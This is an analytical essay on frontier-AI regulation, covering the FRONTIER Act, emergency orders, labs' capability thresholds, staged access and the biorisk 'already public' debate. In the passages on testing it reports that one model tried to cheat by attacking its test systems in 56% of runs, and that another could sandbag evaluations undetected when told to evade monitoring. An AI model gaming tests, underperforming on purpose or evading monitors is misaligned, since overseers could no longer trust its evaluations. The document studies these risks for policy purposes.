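Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based approach avoids some of these accounting problems. A developer may train dozens of models in a year, combine them and keep modifying the result, so it can be hard to say which one crossed a threshold. The company's yearly spending on AI research is easier to establish from its accounts.

Company-level duties also suit risks that don't come from any one product. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, a regulator might want to know how OpenAI isolates its tests, who monitors them and who can stop them. These company practices would matter just as much for its next model.

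Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of ordinary measures of company size. Several leading developers have few employees for large businesses, and a threshold based on size could cover a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed trigger partly avoids this problem because it counts only spending on AI, but it could still miss a company that builds a powerful model cheaply. Bommasani and colleagues give DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model.

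The most drastic proposal of this kind is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Companies worth at least $1 billion would also need congressional approval. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), a chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. The Act would address economic power as well as safety, and it goes far beyond what the control-point argument requires.

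### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a model-based trigger with company-based tiers. Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with Lori Trahan among his co-sponsors. It developed from the pair's June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which had one main class of regulated developer where the new bill has three.

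| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and report on risks from internal use |
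| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier, which must report at least every six months |

The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications by the developer. Each tier also includes the duties of the tiers below it. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says this concentrates oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models.

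The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The verifier's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill limits to certain incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. This is hard to judge because the verifier would have to compare small chances of disaster with benefits that are often easier to see.

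A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence for poor work or lack of independence. The House of Representatives bill also makes verifiers almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. This might persuade more of them to enter the market, but the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence.

The case for regulating developers suggests closing two gaps, the first of which concerns revenue. A company that spent $5 billion on an unreleased model but sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require both spending and revenue. It would have to report serious incidents but would not need a safety framework or annual audit. Yet the Hugging Face breach began with an unreleased model, and a company's revenue has little to do with how well it contains its tests.

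The other gap is that officials could raise the compute threshold but never lower it. The bill tells them to consider improvements in efficiency, but such improvements are a reason to lower the threshold to cover smaller models. If a dangerous ability became possible with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover a developer that had trained only models of that size.

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says this provision is aimed at laws such as California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The bill leaves most rules about use to the states, which could still regulate the people and businesses that deploy or use AI, as Colorado does.

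### Emergency powers

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger is too close to allow one, and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. Companies that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

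An order would normally cover the model, modified versions of it, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the parameters could keep using them. An order would therefore work best on models that are still inside a company or run on its servers.

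The Cato Institute accepts that a government may need to act quickly, but objects to letting officials shut down a model without first persuading a judge. It worries that officials could use this power against a company whose model produces content they dislike. It wants clear criteria, a burden of proof on the government and a fast court procedure for emergencies.

This objection applies with some force to the provisional orders. A developer could ask for a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, but the secretary or an official the secretary chose would decide the case. Under the House of Representatives bill, no court could review a provisional order until there was a final order, except to hear a claim that the power itself is unconstitutional. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, it seems that no court would ever decide whether the facts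 had justified it.

The bill contains some protections. The secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The bill would also bar the rest of the federal government, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on these grounds by any other means. Congress could address more of Cato's objection by letting an order take effect immediately but lapse within a few days unless a judge confirmed it.

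The June 2026 executive order already sets up a milder arrangement, asking developers to give the executive branch early access to new models. Officials can then examine a model while the developer can still change or delay it. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects an unwelcome result can decline. The Cato Institute says Congress should not give officials broad discretion, and cites how the White House has applied its evaluation framework and treated Anthropic.

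### After the November 2026 elections

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the pieces of the original package could be ready for a combined vote in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

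Meanwhile, the Democrats had won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote Senate Bill 1047 and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

The result has strengthened Trahan's position, and she is rewriting the bill. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter laws, making the federal rules a minimum. It would also extend independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, Broadband Breakfast reports. The July text allows emergency orders for imminent catastrophes but gives officials no express power to order corrections for ordinary failings. Lau and colleagues add that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.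 She had not published a full text by late November. Any bill that Congress fails to pass before the new session begins on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

President Trump may be a bigger obstacle. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that could hold the industry back. He prefers the voluntary accord he signed with six technology executives in September, which relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Democrats would be about 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate, so a law that binds developers will probably need either his signature or a good deal of Republican support.

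## Can rules be aimed at dangerous capabilities directly?

A rule aimed at dangerous capabilities has to rely on tests of what a model can do. Most experience with such tests comes from AI companies' own voluntary policies.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments that companies' safety policies share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies intend to test for a model's full abilities, set out when they will do so, and halt development if a dangerous ability appears before suitable safeguards are ready. OpenAI covers compliance with laws such as the EU's AI Act in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which depends on compute thresholds, unlike the company's own safety policy.

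### How a capability rule works

That safety policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the steps in detail. If OpenAI had built the imaginary chatbot, it would first describe a threat, including who might misuse the chatbot and how harm would follow. To be tracked most closely, a risk must have a plausible path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability must also be measurable. The harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be something people could not already cause with older tools.

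The developer then sets a threshold by describing something the chatbot could do that would meaningfully increase the risk, such as helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It is best to write the threshold before testing, because a developer that already knows the results may be tempted to set it just above them.

Next, testers try to find the most the model can do. The finished chatbot would refuse many questions about pathogens, so testing it would partly measure its refusals. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best supporting software available. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives a similar reason for letting trusted testers use a version of its Claude model with the safeguards removed.

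The developer compares the results with the threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. A group of senior staff reviews the results and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The group makes its own judgement, so a high score does not by itself decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

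If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and tests whether they work. The earlier test measured what an attacker could get if every safeguard failed, and this one measures how likely that is. The developer can then release the model, limit who may use certain abilities, or hold the model back. At OpenAI, senior staff recommend one of these options, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

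### The biological and chemical thresholds

OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls the equivalent levels CB-1, which concerns non-novel weapons, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

| Threshold | Assumed user | Help that counts | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with a basic technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating the weapon | A known biological or chemical threat |
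| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | Enabling the expert to develop the weapon, or making it without human intervention | A highly dangerous new threat, or, if no human is involved, a new or already regulated biological one |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to make or obtain the weapon and use it | A weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
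| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replacing one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | A new weapon that could do as much damage as Covid-19, or more |

Each threshold also needs a baseline, and the companies chose different ones. OpenAI compares High with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic suggests comparing CB-2 with the best AI models of 2023.

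High and CB-1 both concern beginners, but High covers only help with making the weapon, while CB-1 also includes help with using it. A model that helped a beginner make a pathogen but not spread it could therefore reach High but not CB-1. Critical and CB-2 differ more. A system that could make a known, regulated pathogen entirely by itself would be Critical, but it might not reach CB-2, because the weapon would not be new.

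The consequences differ as well. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not promise to follow them if its competitors don't.

### How the companies have applied their thresholds

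In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had not shown that the model could help a beginner make a weapon, but it could no longer confidently rule this out. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that check questions and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous information. OpenAI said in June that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as High as a precaution.

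OpenAI followed the same pattern with GPT-6 Astra, this time for cyberattacks. A model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements.

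Further tests removed most of the doubt. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Since the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. It also broke into a well-protected browser and operating system in assessments led by experts. OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

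The designation required safeguards against the model itself as well as its users. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI created a test with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

The threshold did slow OpenAI down, but the company decided for itself when it could continue. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not yet specify safeguards for Critical models, and the company expected to update it before it had such a model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-August that the rewriting was under way and that the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI put new requirements in place and, on 28 August, restarted a large training run it had paused, without needing any outside body to agree that the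 requirements were enough.

Anthropic's recent models have been above its lower biological threshold (CB-1) and, in its judgement, below the higher one (CB-2). *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, called placing Mythos 5 below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It classified Claude Opus 5 the same way, and used the same chemical and biological protections for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as for Opus 5.

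### Staged access

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers the Fable line for general use. Fable 5, for example, had classifiers that Anthropic considered effective at detecting cyber requests. Two customers can therefore use the same parameters but get different help, depending on which version they can access.

OpenAI has done something similar with Astra. Ordinary customers can use the model, but OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the new model went to selected customers of Daybreak Red, which is for authorised work such as testing a client's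 defences by attacking them.

A law could use the same idea. It could let the imaginary developer sell the chatbot to anyone, but require the developer to check who a customer is and where they work before the chatbot answers a narrow set of questions about dangerous pathogens. Most customers would never notice the rule, and the vaccine researcher could get an exemption from the filter. Anthropic already offers such exemptions to some trusted users.

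Staged access works for hosted models because every question goes through computers that the developer or its hosting partner controls. This matters because no single safeguard is reliable. For example, OpenAI tested Astra with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is

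1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. But each of the ten attempts also gives the developer a chance to notice it. OpenAI uses classifiers alongside the refusals, looks for abuse across several conversations, and makes the model more cautious with accounts that seem risky.

None of this works for an open-weight model, because the developer can't give a stranger less than it gives a trusted researcher. Everyone gets the most dangerous version that anyone can recover by fine-tuning. OpenAI takes this into account in its tests, which should include fine-tuning if the company intends to release the weights. A capability rule can still apply to an open-weight model, but it mainly determines whether the developer may publish the model at all. The exception would be a developer that could remove the ability itself, for example by leaving certain papers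 out of the training data, and show that others couldn't cheaply restore it.

Stealing a model's parameters has the same effect as publishing them. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers show that neither use of their products nor theft of the parameters would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. A law on staged access would have to require security, because a single theft could undo it.

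### What tests can miss

A test can show that a model has an ability more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. If a model fails, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may succeed later with better supporting software. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Even experienced testers make simple mistakes. In a 2024 review posted on the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts may look harmless if testers ask it only once, but an attacker can keep asking. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

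A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in tests without being caught when OpenAI told it to evade monitoring. The findings show that OpenAI's monitors might miss sandbagging, but they come largely from tests with such instructions, so they don't show that Astra hides its abilities unprompted.

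High scores can be misleading too. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight companies. Automatically marked question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models quickly came close to full marks on most of the public ones. One of the hardest covers problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on average in their own specialities, and the best models scored higher.

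Ho and Berg conclude that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. A model may answer questions well and still be of little use to someone who lacks a laboratory or practical skill. Human trials can test more directly whether a model is useful to such people, but they take much longer. Ho and Berg did not think the tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they considered Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 largely justified because the tests couldn't rule out that possibility.

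A law that applies only once tests have revealed a dangerous ability gives developers a reason to test badly. A law could instead require safeguards for any model above a certain size unless the developer shows that the model lacks the ability. Developers would then benefit from careful testing, though some harmless models would have unnecessary safeguards. That is usually tolerable for a hosted model, but less so for an open-weight one.

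### Developers that test their own models

Developers have an incentive to underestimate danger, because finding it brings delays and expense. They also publish too little for outsiders to check their findings. Ho and Berg give the example of a trial in which people planned how to obtain a biological weapon, some with help from Opus 4. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the score of people who had only the internet. That group scored 25%, so the threshold seems to have been 125%. Anthropic did not say whether a score above 100% was possible.

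Developers have a good reason to keep some details secret, since a full account of a model's most dangerous answers might help an attacker, but publishing the maximum score on a test would not. As far as Ho and Berg knew in June 2025, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they ran biological tests.

Independent testers could help, and a regulator could see results that the public can't. But Ho and Berg note that outside testers often can't use the newest models before release. Outsiders who must rely on published evidence have an even harder job. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* assessed Anthropic's conclusion that this model had not reached CB-2, and noted how much that conclusion depended on tests that people have to run. Such tests are hard to repeat every time a company releases a model.

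OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. This follows the logic of marginal risk, but it also lets the least careful company influence how careful the others are.

Both companies have therefore asked for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring leading developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI argued that this would keep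 cautious companies from losing out commercially.

### Vague words and changing thresholds

These policies depend heavily on vague words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the High threshold in biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people have the basic background that OpenAI assumes, that is either 100 people or a million. The commentary also criticises the High threshold for cyberattacks because it requires automation, although a model might make human attackers far more effective before it could replace them.

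A company can tolerate such vagueness because it interprets its own policy. A court would find it harder to fine a developer for misjudging what "significant" means. Legislators could choose a number instead, such as a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of beginners who complete a set of laboratory tasks. That would be clearer, but the tasks would measure the real danger only indirectly and could soon be out of date. Bommasani and colleagues write that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science, and advise policymakers to be ready to replace a measure as well as change its threshold.

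Companies already change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026 to make it follow the threat more closely. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, says the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic called the change a clarification.

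The new threshold is more specific but also seems harder to reach. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers sounds closer to the old threshold than to the new one. Such changes matter more if a law requires developers to follow their own policies, as the FRONTIER Act would for large developers. A company could then change its legal duties by editing a definition, unless someone else had to approve the edit.

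### The cost to defenders

In cybersecurity, defenders often need the same help as attackers. A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, and may have to exploit it to learn how serious it is. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. If OpenAI had refused to build such a model, those flaws might have remained for an attacker to find.

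Safeguards on the general version also interfere with legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt tasks that seem unrelated to security.

Such errors are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 requests in a million come from attackers, and that a filter blocks 95% of those requests and 1% of all others. It would block 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 105 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Even a good filter will mostly block legitimate requests when attacks are rare enough.

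Vetting can restore access for some of those people. It suits large security firms, which have a reputation to check and staff to fill in the forms. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the model just as much but have no employer to vouch for them. If approval takes weeks, an attacker with a downloaded model of similar ability can start first.

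## If the information is already public, what does a model add?

Vetting and filters hinder legitimate users, which would be hard to defend if an attacker could get the same help from a library. When Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's practice of publishing its Llama models in 2024, he wrote that people should start by asking whether a model makes more harm possible than a quick web search does, according to Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reports that an American commission on biotechnology and national security concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon because they offered nothing new beyond what was on the internet.

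### The availability argument

Put as strongly as possible, the argument has four steps:

1. A model learns from public text and only repeats what is in it.
2. Anyone who wants the information can get it from a library or a search engine.
3. Governments don't restrict libraries or search engines for this reason.
4. Restricting the model would therefore prevent no harm, and would treat like cases differently.

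Someone who accepts this argument can still think the information is dangerous. The argument is that the danger is the same with or without the model, so the model's marginal risk is zero.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn developed the argument in a 2023 essay, *Propaganda or Science*, which sets two tests for anyone who wants to ban open-weight models because of bioterrorism. Under the substitution test, they must have evidence that models can or will provide "information that humans cannot also easily access through other means". Stopping a model from explaining how to make gunpowder, for example, is pointless because an encyclopedia explains it too. Under the blocker test, they must also show that a lack of information is a serious obstacle. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone.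 If knowledge were only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a bioweapon, 1a3orn argues, a model could remove only that 0.1%.

Both tests are reasonable, but a lot depends on the word "easily", and on whether information is all that a model provides.

### More than repeating public text

Suppose a beginner wants to repair an old motorcycle. They could get several kinds of help, and only some of them come from a library.

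| Function | What the beginner gets | Where else they could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | The workshop manual | A library or search engine |
| Selecting | The two pages that apply to this engine | A search engine, to some extent |
| Explaining | The manual's jargon in words the beginner knows | A teacher |
| Tailoring | A plan that suits the tools in the garage | A mechanic |
| Troubleshooting | The likely reason the engine still won't start | An experienced mechanic |
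| Discovering | A repair that nobody has described before | An inventive engineer |
| Acting | The finished work | A paid mechanic |

A model can find information, explain it to suit the reader and answer follow-up questions in a single conversation, even if every fact it uses is in print. A library can only supply books, which give every reader the same explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that information relevant to biological and chemical weapons is already online, but finds that models let novices reach it and put it in context faster than internet searches alone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) adds that models can translate expert concepts into accessible language.

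Selecting the right papers is hard. Suppose the laboratory assistant's worrying answer depends on combining three particular papers out of a thousand. A search engine can find each of them, but there are about 166 million ways to choose three papers from a thousand, and none of the three shows which others it belongs with. An expert would know where to look but a beginner probably wouldn't, so a model that brings the papers together has given the beginner a combination that no single source contained. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, makes this point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* He sees a stark difference between getting a synthesised answer to a typed question and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

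AI models can produce new information, which contradicts the claim that they only repeat what is already public. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes a foundation model that produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind tool, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. But these are mostly specialised tools, and they aren't easy to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and got lost in the results. This difficulty may not last. One researcher the reporter interviewed expects AI agents to start running such tools for people and explaining the output in ordinary language.

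The argument that a model adds little when the information is already public is weakest for models that can act on that information. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra exploited published software flaws. Anyone could have read about those flaws, but most readers could not have turned the descriptions into working attacks. In cybersecurity, a model can therefore add a great deal of risk without revealing anything secret.

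Models could do much less when people first made the availability argument. Platformer found Zuckerberg's reasoning sound enough in 2024, but only because models could then do little more than repeat what they had learned. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more guarded, writing in a statement about superintelligence that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

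### Who could have found it anyway?

Information that is available to everyone isn't equally accessible to everyone. Imagine three people who want to understand the same difficult procedure, with invented figures for how long it takes them:

| Person | Hours with a search engine | Hours with a model | Gives up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined expert | 10 | 5 | 500 hours |
| Capable amateur | 300 | 60 | 100 hours |
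| Impulsive novice | 2,000 | 400 | 3 hours |

The information is equally available to all three. With or without the model, the expert succeeds and the novice fails, though the model saves the expert an afternoon. Only the amateur's result changes, because the model shortens the task to a time they are willing to spend. A model could also change the novice's result, but only if it were more than a hundred times faster.

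The availability argument is therefore right about experts, at least for information in their own field. But experts aren't necessarily the least worrying users. Most of the biosecurity specialists who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices, because a disgruntled virologist who uses AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person. An expert may also know one part of the work very well and little about the rest. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent, but it could have killed far more if it had released the sarin effectively. Its chemists had managed to make the sarin, but the cult still needed help with planning.

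Transformer also reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This is reassuring about people who already have the skill, since hardly any of them want to carry out an attack, but less so about models, which might pass some of that skill to people who do.

A model might have more effect on whether an impulsive novice tries than on whether they succeed. In a paper that 1a3orn criticises, researchers who tested whether an open-weight model could help people obtain a pandemic virus claim that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". In response to a similar claim in another paper, 1a3orn asks why models would create this impression when YouTube, textbooks and community laboratories don't. A model might do so because it can tell a person that a plan looks feasible with their own budget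 and education. But this is a guess about psychology, and a model might equally put people off by explaining how hard the work is.

### Libraries, search engines and tutors

Search engines are partly regulated. Under American copyright law, they can lose legal protection if they ignore valid requests to remove links to pirated material. Europeans can ask them to remove some results about themselves, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to assess and reduce certain risks to society. None of these rules stops a search engine from indexing ordinary biology papers, so the premise that search engines are unregulated is mostly right about dangerous science. However, courts have sometimes treated a compilation of public facts differently from the facts themselves.

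To support the comparison, 1a3orn imagines that nobody had invented Google's method of ranking web pages until 2020. Worried researchers could then have warned that search engines simplify information for non-experts and save them from digging through printed journals. Most people would not have accepted this as a reason to ban search engines, so it can't be enough to justify a ban on models either.

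This shows that making information easier to find isn't a sufficient reason to ban something. Search engines may well have added risk by helping some criminals, but society accepts this because they help everyone else far more. If people accept models for the same reason, they are judging that the benefits outweigh the harms, which may not be true of a tool that helps attackers more than a search engine does.

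A human tutor may be a better comparison. In a comment on *Propaganda or Science*, a co-author of the pandemic virus paper objected that models are useful mainly because they are "basically cheap domain experts", who can explain the nuances of an experiment or help with data. Expert help of this kind isn't public the way a book is. A model without safeguards spares a would-be attacker from having to find a human adviser who has the right knowledge, is willing to help and won't go to the police.

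In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), he said the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025 had asked ChatGPT about weapons and about when he would encounter more people on campus. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that people could find in public sources online, and had not encouraged any crime. Uthmeier said his prosecutors had told him that if a person had given the same answers, they would charge that person with murder.

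OpenAI's reply would be a weak defence for a human accomplice. Someone who knows that a friend is planning a shooting and tells him when the campus is busy isn't excused because the timetable is online. But the help is a crime because the helper knows about the plan, and a librarian who gives a stranger the same timetable without knowing of any plan has done nothing wrong. Uthmeier said that he was uncertain whether OpenAI was criminally liable and that he would look at who knew what.

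The comparison with a tutor therefore supports a duty to stop helping when the conversation reveals a harmful plan, and perhaps to refuse a few kinds of request from strangers altogether, as a cautious human expert would. It doesn't support a general ban on answering questions about public facts.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Even a model that supplies no new facts could make a catastrophe much more likely. The figures here are invented. Suppose 1,000 people would like to carry out a biological attack. Without a model, 2% of them try, and 0.1% of those who try succeed:

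1,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.02 expected successes

With a model that explains and troubleshoots, the work looks more manageable, so 4% try, and 0.3% of those succeed:

1,000 × 0.04 × 0.003 = 0.12 expected successes

The expected number of successes is six times as high, because twice as many people try and each is three times as likely to succeed, even though everyone in the example could have read the same facts in a library. Of those who try with the model's help, 99.7% still fail, but the risk is serious if a single success could kill many thousands of people.

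Now suppose success depends on practical skill that a model can't teach. The success rate stays at 0.1%, although the model still persuades more people to try:

1,000 × 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.04 expected successes

The increase falls by four-fifths, from 0.10 to 0.02. Even this may be too high, because people who try only when the work looks easy are probably less capable than those who would have tried anyway. If the 20 extra people have a success rate of 0.01%, the expected number of successes is 0.022, only 10% more than without the model. If no one else tries because of the model, it adds nothing to the expected number.

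*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a more serious model with a similar structure. It covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus, and divides people into those with laboratory doctorates, those with science or engineering degrees, and others. For each category, it estimates how many people there are, how many could make a virus, how many would get caught and how many would try. It then estimates how often an attack would become an epidemic and how many people would die.

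In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus from about 1% to 11%. It also doubles the tiny share of graduates who would try in a given year, and helps attackers plan. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters gave slightly lower estimates, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

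These figures assume that AI has such effects, and they are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the ranges overlap. Still, the estimate shows which assumptions matter. For example, someone who thinks the risk is negligible could accept the calculation but deny that a model could ever teach one graduate in ten to make a virus.

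### Is practical skill the real barrier?

Many sceptics do deny this, because they think the main barrier is tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing. Textbooks alone can't teach a theatre student to measure a tiny volume of liquid without contaminating it, or to work out why an experiment failed. People with laboratory experience often find this objection the most convincing. A commenter with a degree in molecular biology wrote under *Propaganda or Science* that a would-be bioterrorist would do better to enrol in a microbiology course, which would provide practical training and access to equipment.

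Some tacit knowledge is manual skill, such as keeping a sample clean, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, suggests that demonstrations may teach this better than text. But some is judgement that experts could put into words if somebody asked the right question. The pandemic virus paper's co-author recalled starting work in a laboratory and asking senior students less about how to hold a pipette than about how to check whether an experiment had worked, which is the kind of question a model can answer.

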